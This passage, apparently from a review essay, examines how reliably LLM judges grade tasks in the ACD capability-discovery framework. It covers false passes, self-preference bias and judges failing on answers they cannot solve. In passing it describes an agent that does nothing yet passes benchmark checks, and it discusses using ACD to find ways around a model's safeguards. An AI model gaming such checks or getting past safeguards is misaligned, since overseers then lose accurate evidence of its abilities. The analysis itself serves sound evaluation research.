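| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |

GPT-4o did worst with the "step by step" opener on grade-school arithmetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst with a blank space on harder mathematics problems. The fourth judge in the table is the model that AC/DC uses to grade its tasks. None of these models is recent, so a current judge may do better, but it would need its own test. Measuring its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers would not be a substitute. GPT-4o's kappa with human graders was 0.90 on 500 such answers because they are hardly ever blank.

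Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote over five judgments did not reliably fix the problem. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The test changed both at once, so it can't show which one caused the increase. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better, lowering the larger model's figure on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question itself and crediting the response with the result. ACD can't easily do the same, because most of its tasks have no reference answer and the judge needs the instructions to understand a submission.

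It is uncertain how much of this applies to ACD. ACD doesn't train its subject on the verdicts, so nothing pushes the subject towards empty answers, but they can still arise by accident. ACD cuts off each response at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the judge may see only a fragment if the subject runs out of room. The same can happen if the subject puts its solution in the wrong place. Llama3-8B sometimes looped until it reached the limit, and the printed examples of this were all correctly graded as failures.

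Grading code can also pass empty attempts. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests, and it scores most tasks by checking whether the database ends up in the correct state. For some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should end up unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on flaws in such tests, found that an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail tasks. More attempts don't change those scores, since doing nothing passes the same tasks every time.

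A judge can also overstate success when it reads only what an agent reports. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-service and sales software, grading the final reply alone overstated the success of four agent systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, compared with also checking what they had done. ACD's published tasks are all text, so they mostly avoid this problem. But Lu and colleagues name agent tasks as a future extension, and a judge that graded only final answers on those tasks would have the same weakness.

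### How a wrong verdict spreads

The scientist is the first to act on a verdict, when it revises a draft. After a false pass, it may increase the difficulty of a task the subject already couldn't do. After a false fail, it may leave a broken scoring function alone, because its instructions allow failure as long as the task is valid.

In each new round, the scientist sees the full code of an earlier family that the subject succeeded at. Scoring code that passes every answer always qualifies as an example and code that fails every answer never does, so lenient code has more chances to be copied than strict code. Suppose 5 percent of the families in an archive pass any answer. If the subject passes 85 percent of the others, the lenient families make up only 5.8 percent of the possible examples, but if a weak subject passes 30 percent of the others, they make up 15 percent. The prompt's reminder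 about badly implemented tasks covers only earlier failures. One could check the published archives to see whether lenient code builds up over 5,000 generations.

The novelty filter may add its own bias. Because it takes into account whether the subject succeeded, a success wrongly graded as a failure can look like a new discovery when the subject truly succeeded on similar tasks. If graded correctly, it would have looked like another of those successes.

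Grading errors also carry over when tasks are reused to test another model. Lu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on all 1,330 task families without changing the scoring functions. A judge that passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones shrinks every true difference between two models to 70 percent of its size, and a more lenient judge shrinks it further. Lu and colleagues found a narrower gap between Llama3-8B and GPT-4o on imaginative writing than on multi-step reasoning. Llama3-8B may really be closer to GPT-4o on imaginative writing, but a judge that passes nearly every story would also narrow the gap.

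In the last step, the scientist writes a report from the verdicts and the subject's answers. Its prompts require it to analyze why each selected success or failure was surprising and what it reveals, but not to check whether the verdict was correct. The report therefore explains any grading error among them as if it were a real success or failure. The report on GPT-4o describes its results in advanced mathematics as "a critical shortcoming". That cluster has 31 families with a success rate of 54.8 percent, so the claim rests on 14 recorded failures. The paper prints two false fails, both in mathematics. If both were among the 14, correcting them would raise the success rate to 61 percent. GPT-4o would still look weaker in mathematics than elsewhere, but a few more errors of the same kind would change that conclusion.

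Even a correct verdict can lead to a false report of capability. The paper presents GPT-4o's solution to a 17-clue "Einstein's riddle" as evidence of strong reasoning because the variant could not be found online. But the puzzle printed in the appendix has 15 clues, and they match the classic "zebra puzzle" that has circulated since the 1960s. GPT-4o's answer is right, but it may have come from training data rather than reasoning.

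Feng and colleagues measured how such errors can affect later decisions. They graded answers by exact string matching, then used the grades to choose between methods for adjusting a model's stated confidence. On 141 test answers, string matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen methods seemed better than leaving the confidence alone when judged by these grades, but were worse when judged by human grades. With these methods, a system that answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8 would have withheld about 57 more correct answers per 100 to stop 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a second set of questions and may have been zero. The errors did harm in the first set because they were all in the same direction and so added up, whereas random errors would have partly cancelled.

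### When the ability is dangerous

Lu and colleagues suggest using ACD before a model's release, for instance to discover a new way around its safeguards. For an ability like that, a false pass leads someone to spend time investigating and find nothing, while a false fail means that the developer releases the model without knowing it has the ability.

The first row of the table could describe 1,000 tasks that each test a different dangerous ability, with a subject that has 100 of those abilities. The judge reports 270 successes, of which 90 are real. If reviewing a task takes an hour, checking the reported successes takes three hours for each real ability found. The other ten real abilities are among the 730 reported failures, where finding them would take 73 hours each. When the abilities are dangerous, a list that is two thirds false alarms may be acceptable, and the greater worry is the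 ten missed abilities that nobody looks for.

For an ability that people want to rely on, a false pass is worse than a false fail. GPT-4o passed all 41 task families on interpreting legal texts and drafting contracts. If some of those passes are false, a firm might trust the model with contracts that it gets wrong, whereas a false fail would only have led the firm to miss out on a useful tool.

The three-out-of-five rule also suits the second kind of ability better than the first. If a subject has a one-in-five chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, ACD would record a success only 5.8 percent of the time even with a perfect judge, by the same calculation as before. A person who wanted to misuse the model could keep trying until it succeeded. Requiring only one success would raise the 5.8 percent to 67 percent. But if the judge independently passed each wrong answer 20 percent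 of the time, ACD would then also record a success on 67 percent of the tasks that the subject can't do at all.

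## Can a judge grade an answer it could not have worked out itself?

ACD uses a model judge to grade most of its tasks. Lu and colleagues justify this by arguing that recognising a successful solution is often easier than producing one. If so, GPT-4o could reliably grade answers to tasks that it would fail as the subject. The argument is sound for many tasks, including some famous puzzles, but weaker for others. Experiments since 2023 suggest that judges are least reliable on the questions they would get wrong themselves.

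### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku may take many false starts, but a judge can check a completed grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 takes one line. In the "Einstein's riddle" task from ACD's archive, a judge can test the proposed arrangement against each clue. In the archive's quadratic equation task, it can substitute 1 and -2.5 into the equation. If both satisfy it, the list is complete, because a quadratic has at most two roots.

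Each of these tasks has a short list of conditions that the answer either meets or doesn't. A small change to the question can make the answer much harder to check. For example, a judge can easily check that a delivery route visits every city, but to check that it is the shortest such route, the judge has to rule out all the others.

For the frustum, the only way to check the volume is to calculate it, so the judge has to redo the subject's work. A long derivation is even harder to check because the judge has to follow every line. With a specialist fact, such as a rule of Lojban grammar, thinking for longer may not help a judge that hasn't learned it. If a task involves an invented language and supplies the rules, the judge can apply them sentence by sentence. If the subject makes up the rules as well, the judge can only look for contradictions, because it has nothing outside the answer to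 compare it with.

Even an easy check can go wrong, since ACD's judge failed the quadratic answer.

### Judges misled by the answer in front of them

A model may misgrade answers to a problem that it can solve. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with answers from two much weaker models. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and with the default prompt it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. One error was on an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately, but the answers it was grading had misled it.

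When the prompt had GPT-4 write its own solution first, the failures fell from 14 to 6. When it included a reference solution, they fell to 3. Ten questions are a small sample, but the experiment shows that being able to solve a problem isn't enough. The judge also has to work out the solution, and a confident wrong answer can mislead it. ACD's judge writes a brief rationale before its verdict, which is not the same as solving the task independently.

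### Solving and judging the same questions

We can compare the two skills directly by giving a model the same questions in both roles. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *JudgeBench*, using hard questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. From each they took one right and one wrong answer, which gave 350 pairs. The judge has to pick the right answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so they are similar in style and the judge can't succeed by preferring the better-written one.

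Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and conflicting verdicts count as an error. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept that guess would score 50 percent, while one that guessed again each time would score about 25 percent.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model solved by itself and the percentage of pairs that it judged correctly:

| Model | Overall: solved | Overall: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
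|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, three of the four models judged about as well as they solved. All four were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, which supports the argument behind ACD's judge. In coding, they were all better at solving. Running a program is an easy way to test it, but these judges only read the code, and tracing a program by reading it can be harder than writing one.

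The similarity between models' accuracy at solving and at judging is weaker evidence than it looks. For GPT-4o, it partly results from the study's design, because the questions were ones GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

Tan and colleagues also ran a test closer to ACD's setup, in which GPT-4o graded GPT-4o. They made 270 new pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8 percent on its own. The other four judges dropped by between 1 and 7 points, so the new pairs were somewhat harder for everyone, but hardly enough to explain Claude's drop of almost 20 points. Claude wrote both answers in every pair, so the drop can't be due to Claude favouring its own work either. The most likely explanation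 is that a model has trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on questions it answers inconsistently.

### What a reference answer changes

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the link between answering and grading question by question. They had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, and added 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, under instructions to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The same financial professionals graded the responses to the finance questions. The researchers left out the 14 percent of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

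Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the responses without a reference, with a reference that it had written itself, and with one written by a person. Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions that a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement (kappa) with the human graders when it graded one response at a time, as ACD's judge does:

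| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

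Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had got wrong itself. GPT-4o's kappa on these questions was 0.16 (±0.14), and it rose to 0.81 on the same responses when GPT-4o had a human reference. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which probably differs between the two halves of the table, so comparing the halves is risky. But within each half, the responses are the same with and without a reference, so the mix can't explain the rise from 0.16 to 0.81.

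These results also show the limits of having the judge write its own solution first. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, using its own solution as a reference raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, because the judge was comparing the responses with a wrong solution. So this remedy, which worked for Zheng and colleagues, seems to help with carelessness much more than with a lack of ability.

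Whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. For questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement was 0.61 when they used GPT-4o's own references, which people had verified. It was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had earlier found that models given a reference could judge accurately even when they had first answered the question wrongly.

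Without a reference, judges tend to be too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what the judges knew about each task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it stood. As the title suggests, in experiments covering three languages they found judges giving wrong answers too much credit when the reference was missing. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 12 judge models that rated responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings crowded together near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when there is nothing to compare them with. (Those were general chat prompts, and some of the responses may have deserved the high ratings.)

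#### How far this applies to discovered tasks

ACD's judge usually grades without a reference answer, and Krumdick and colleagues included GPT-4o among the judges they tested, so their results apply fairly directly to ACD's calculations and factual questions. They apply less well to stories and dialogues, where there is no single correct answer for a judge to know.

On open-ended tasks, a reference answer can make a judge less precise. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. When the judge saw the original article, a smaller share of its complaints were mistaken, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain in precision. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference helped on questions with a single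 answer.

A judge with a good reference can still grade badly if it fails to apply the reference or overrules it. In the Polish exam study, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and still gave high marks to scripts that the committee failed. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts the answer the judge would have given. Krumdick and colleagues also found some cases where the judge overruled the reference, but those references were deliberately wrong, so the judge was right to do so.

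Reference answers also take a long time to produce. Each question and answer in the finance set took about an hour to write, clean and verify. At that rate, ACD's 1,330 task families, with two tasks each, would take about 2,660 hours. The work would take less time because ACD's questions already exist, but even 15 minutes per task would add 665 hours of expert work to a run that cost $450.

### When the judge lacks a fact

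A judge may also fail because it lacks information it needs, however well it reasons. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When given the passages too, the same judge found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

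Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, check a set of claims with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and sound claims, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source therefore raised accuracy by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed it by about 0.02. The researchers had also used a theory of regulation to make numerical predictions, which they recorded in advance. Most of these predictions failed, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory.

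ACD's judge always has the task's instructions, which contain everything needed to grade a logic puzzle or a set of text transformations. When a task depends on outside facts, such as the grammar of an existing constructed language or the wording of a statute, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

A judge that can't work out an answer could look up the facts. Feng and colleagues built a grader that searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer under review can't influence the search, and condenses the results into a short note for the judge. They tested the effect of retrieved facts on 26 correct answers that had been marked wrong because of the dataset's references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. On fresh questions, the finished grader had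 a lower average error than the best conventional grader (0.077 against 0.112) because it marked down fewer correct answers, though it gave wrong answers slightly higher scores (0.073 on average, against 0.027). These were trivia questions about well-documented facts. A search would help ACD's judge with Lojban, but not with a language that the subject has just made up.

### Why this matters most for the hardest tasks

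The most informative tasks are those near the limit of what the subject can do, since we already know that GPT-4o can do easy ones like repeating a greeting. When the same model is both subject and judge, tasks near that limit are also the hardest for it to grade.

A simple model shows what could go wrong. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to a question with one right answer, and passes a submission only if the two match. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge's answer is right, and $m$ the probability that the judge and the subject have made the same mistake when both are wrong. If the judge's success on a task doesn't depend on the subject's, then

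$$\text{false fail rate} = 1 - s \qquad\qquad \text{false pass rate} = (1 - s)\,m$$

The figures below are invented and use $m = 0.5$, which is high but conceivable when one model fills both roles. The last column shows how much a pass multiplies the odds that the submission is right.

| Judge's chance of solving the task | False fail rate | False pass rate | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
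| 90% | 10% | 5% | × 18 |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | × 3 |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | × 0.86 |

In the last row, a pass is weak evidence that the submission is wrong, because it means the submission agrees with a judge that is usually wrong. A subject more capable than its judge would look incapable, because the judge would fail 70 percent of its correct answers.

Real judges don't follow this model exactly. They can sometimes recognise a right answer that they wouldn't have found, as the maths scores in JudgeBench suggest. They may also skip the calculation and go by how plausible the answer looks, and then they pass too many wrong answers instead of failing too many right ones. ACD's survey fits this last pattern better, since the judge seemed too generous on harder tasks. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error is more common can't tell whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient.

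Agent tasks seem to have a similar problem. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 cases in which an agent makes a series of tool calls, with later calls depending on earlier ones. The judges were less accurate on harder cases, and showing them the correct calls had mixed effects.

A partial statistical fix is to have people check a few of the judge's verdicts and use these to correct the rest. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in practice were even smaller.

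### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

As in PaperBench, reasoning models do much better than GPT-4o as judges. The table shows the percentage of JudgeBench pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly, next to OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini (low) | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
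| o3-mini (medium) | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The gains are large, especially in coding, where o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 pairs correctly. Going from low to high effort added about 20 points in reasoning but less than 5 in knowledge, which makes sense if extra thinking helps a judge check steps but not recall facts. In a more recent comparison, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a strong commercial judge scored between 61.5 and 86.8 percent on a group of public benchmarks that includes JudgeBench, so it got at least 13 percent of the JudgeBench pairs wrong. Other current judges may do better.

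But these scores measure how well newer judges spot GPT-4o's mistakes, not how well a judge can grade a subject as strong as itself. Claude's drop from 64.3 to 44.8 percent suggests that this is much harder. Repeating Tan and colleagues' procedure with a current model that generates the pairs and then judges them could test this.

The tasks may also get harder as the models improve. ACD's scientist adjusts difficulty to the subject, so a stronger subject tends to get harder tasks. A stronger scientist may also propose tasks that are harder to grade, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. If developers upgrade the scientist, subject and judge together, the judge may have as much trouble with the hardest tasks as before, even though it makes fewer mistakes on any fixed set of questions.

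Upgrading the judge helps more when the tested model stays the same. A developer testing a small model can use a much larger one as judge, and most tasks at the limit of the small model's ability will be easy for the larger one. No stronger judge exists for the strongest current model, whose unknown abilities cause the most concern. Even when the judge and the tested model improve together, a better judge would make fewer mistakes on ordinary arithmetic and simple puzzles, which don't get harder from one generation of models to the next.

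## Does a judge favour answers from its own model or model family?

GPT-4o graded its own answers in two of ACD's three full runs. A model that grades its own answers may score them higher than they deserve, which is called *self-preference*. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's developer or model series, as when GPT-4o overrates answers from GPT-3.5. Most studies find some of both, but the amount varies widely between judges, and a few judges grade their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. The main danger for ACD is that the judge will accept wrong answers, because judges often miss mistakes that they would have made themselves.

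### Separating preference from quality

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be right. If GPT-4o picks its own answers over Llama3-8B's in 90 percent of comparisons, that could be bias, but a fair judge might do the same because GPT-4o is much stronger. We therefore can't infer much about bias from how often a judge picks its own answers unless we also know how good the answers were.

One remedy is to bring in an outside standard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took a vote of three other models as their "gold" judgment and defined the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge):

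$$\text{DBG} = \text{judge's win rate for its own answers} - \text{gold win rate for the same answers}$$

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen's answers had a win rate of 52.3 percent when Qwen judged, 50.0 percent when Llama judged, and 54.5 percent when the gold judges did. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means that, if anything, it underrated its own answers slightly. Comparing its judgments only with Llama's would suggest a slight bias in its own favour.

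The gold standard consists of judgments by other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). On 100 pairs that people also judged, the two groups' win rates were close, at 66 and 63 percent, but the groups agreed on only 74 of the pairs. This much disagreement makes DBG scores of two or three points hard to trust.

The DBG score can also make a weak judge look biased when it is only choosing at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, paired with Llama-3.1-70B, and 2.1 for the 14B version, and conclude that larger models are less biased. But suppose the gold judges gave the 0.5B model's answers a win rate of 8 percent. A judge that chose at random would give them 50 percent, and so score 42 points without favouring its own answers.

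Another remedy is to adjust for quality statistically. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers, one at a time, on six qualities such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people scored every answer too. The researchers then fitted a regression which, leaving out a term for the quality being scored, looks like this:

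$$\text{judge's score} = \text{leniency} + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own} + \lambda \times \text{family} + \text{error}$$

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. Both are 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own leniency, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The coefficient $\gamma$ is how much higher a judge scores its own answers than equally good answers from unrelated models. For example, if leniency is 0, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, an answer that people scored at 0.5 gets 0.40 from this judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

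The regression is only as reliable as the human scores. If people miss a real difference in quality that the judge detects, the regression counts that difference as self-preference. The three raters all gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28.

### Holding the answer fixed

The last remedy does not need a true score. Several judges rate the same answer, to test whether a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it rates it more favourably than the others do. The answer's quality is the same for every judge, so it cannot explain differences between their ratings.

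Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. Judges from all four families then compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of $194 \times 6 \times 2 \times 4 = 9{,}312$ judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

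Each comparison has one point to share. The winner takes it, or the two answers get half each if the judge calls a tie or changes its choice when the order changes. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share that judge $j$ gives to family $c$. The six pairs share out six points and each family takes part in three of them, so a judge's four averages always add up to $6/3 = 2$. We can split each average into parts:

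$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

The term $b_c$ is how far family $c$'s answers are above or below average for the judges as a group, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives them. Both are deviations from an average, so the $b$ terms sum to zero, as do the $\gamma$ terms along any row (one judge) or column (one family of answers).

The obvious way to measure the bias of family $f$ is to stay in its judge's row and compare the support for its own family with the support for the other three. The row adds up to 2, so the other three average

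$$\frac{2 - P(f,f)}{3} = 0.5 - \frac{b_f + \gamma_{ff}}{3}$$

Subtracting this from $P(f,f) = 0.5 + b_f + \gamma_{ff}$ gives

$$\text{row contrast} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The quality term $b_f$ is still there, so a family with good answers will look biased.

The alternative is to stay in the column, with the same answers, and compare the judges. The other three judges' $\gamma$ terms add up to $-\gamma_{ff}$, so their average support is $0.5 + b_f - \gamma_{ff}/3$. Now the subtraction removes $b_f$:

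$$\text{column contrast} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The two contrasts lead to different conclusions about the same data. All figures below are percentages or percentage points:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Column contrast | Row contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
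| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges give their own families the same lift, but the row contrast makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst. Across the four families, the row contrast had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength, as estimated from the panel's own verdicts, and the column contrast had a correlation of −0.24. The overall lift was 6.7 points.

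The column contrast assumes that the other judges are a fair reference, but a judge might score its own family's answers higher because they have real merits that the other judges' scores don't reflect. Awuni and colleagues checked this on 248 pairs where two human raters agreed, and adjusting for the human verdict didn't shrink the effect. A repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave 6.6 points. The overall figure depends on which judges are included, though, and falls to 3.7 points without Qwen's.

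The estimate of family preference may also be too low for judges that respond to content. The judges changed their choice on 55.4 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and those pairs count as ties, so they can't show a family preference. Among the remaining pairs the lift was 21.1 points, but the judges that switch least often contribute most of these pairs, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate. ACD's judge reads one answer at a time, so answer order can't affect it.

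### How much judges differ

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, the three models in ACD's experiments. The two GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models barely favoured theirs, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

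The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so a bonus could decide which of them scores higher. For the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bonus was larger on logical correctness than on most other qualities, which is a problem when the judge has to decide whether an answer is right.

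Other work finds the opposite for GPT-4o. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge pairs of answers to a set of hard chat prompts and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38 percent lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90 percent higher. Both results may be right, because Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of other models, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues mainly compared them with people's. If the other models overrated GPT-4o's answers by more than GPT-4o did, its ratings of its own answers would be lower than theirs but still higher than people's.

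*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and found self-preference in every judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told which model wrote them. To measure self-preference, the researchers took the average rank an answer got from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank its own model gave it. A positive result means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did on average.

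| Judge | Places gained from own model | Difference in score (0–5 scale) | Comparisons won by its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
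| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The average gain was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

The measure cannot show a large self-preference when the other judges already rank a model's answers near the top. They placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could raise its own answers by only about one place when it was the judge. It raised them by 0.97 places, close to the maximum possible.

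The score column matters more for ACD than the ranks, because a pass-or-fail judge compares each answer with a standard, not with seven other answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, because it was strict with every model's answers. If Terra were ACD's judge, it might fail more of its own answers than an outside judge would, despite strongly preferring them.

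Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so it is not yet known how often a judge that ranked its own answer first was correct. In a further test using simulated consultations, the average gain was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Researchers can separate justified confidence from bias by using questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, general knowledge and coding. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

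When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on general knowledge.

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a model is right in 95 pairs out of 100, and picks its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or 96 percent, but it has still chosen its own answer in four of the five pairs where it was wrong. Someone using the judge to choose the better model would hardly notice these errors, but someone looking for the model's failures would miss most of them.

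It is less clear that the judge chooses a wrong answer *because* the answer is its own. As the last section described, judges do badly on questions they can't answer. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell the two answers apart, and might have picked the same wrong answer if another model had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this with a baseline that previous studies lacked: comparisons that don't include the judge's own answer. In repeats of four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

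Much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may therefore be lack of ability. In ACD, both causes produce the same false pass, but they need different remedies. A judge from another family would help against self-preference, but it would help against lack of ability only if it can solve the task or at least makes different mistakes from the model it judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful cases. This is more likely to work by improving the judge's ability than by reducing its self-preference.

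#### Pass-or-fail verdicts on single answers

The evidence closest to ACD comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges looked at one answer at a time and decided whether it met each criterion in a list. A program had already settled the truth for two of their three sets of tasks. They could therefore calculate false pass rates directly, and compare them:

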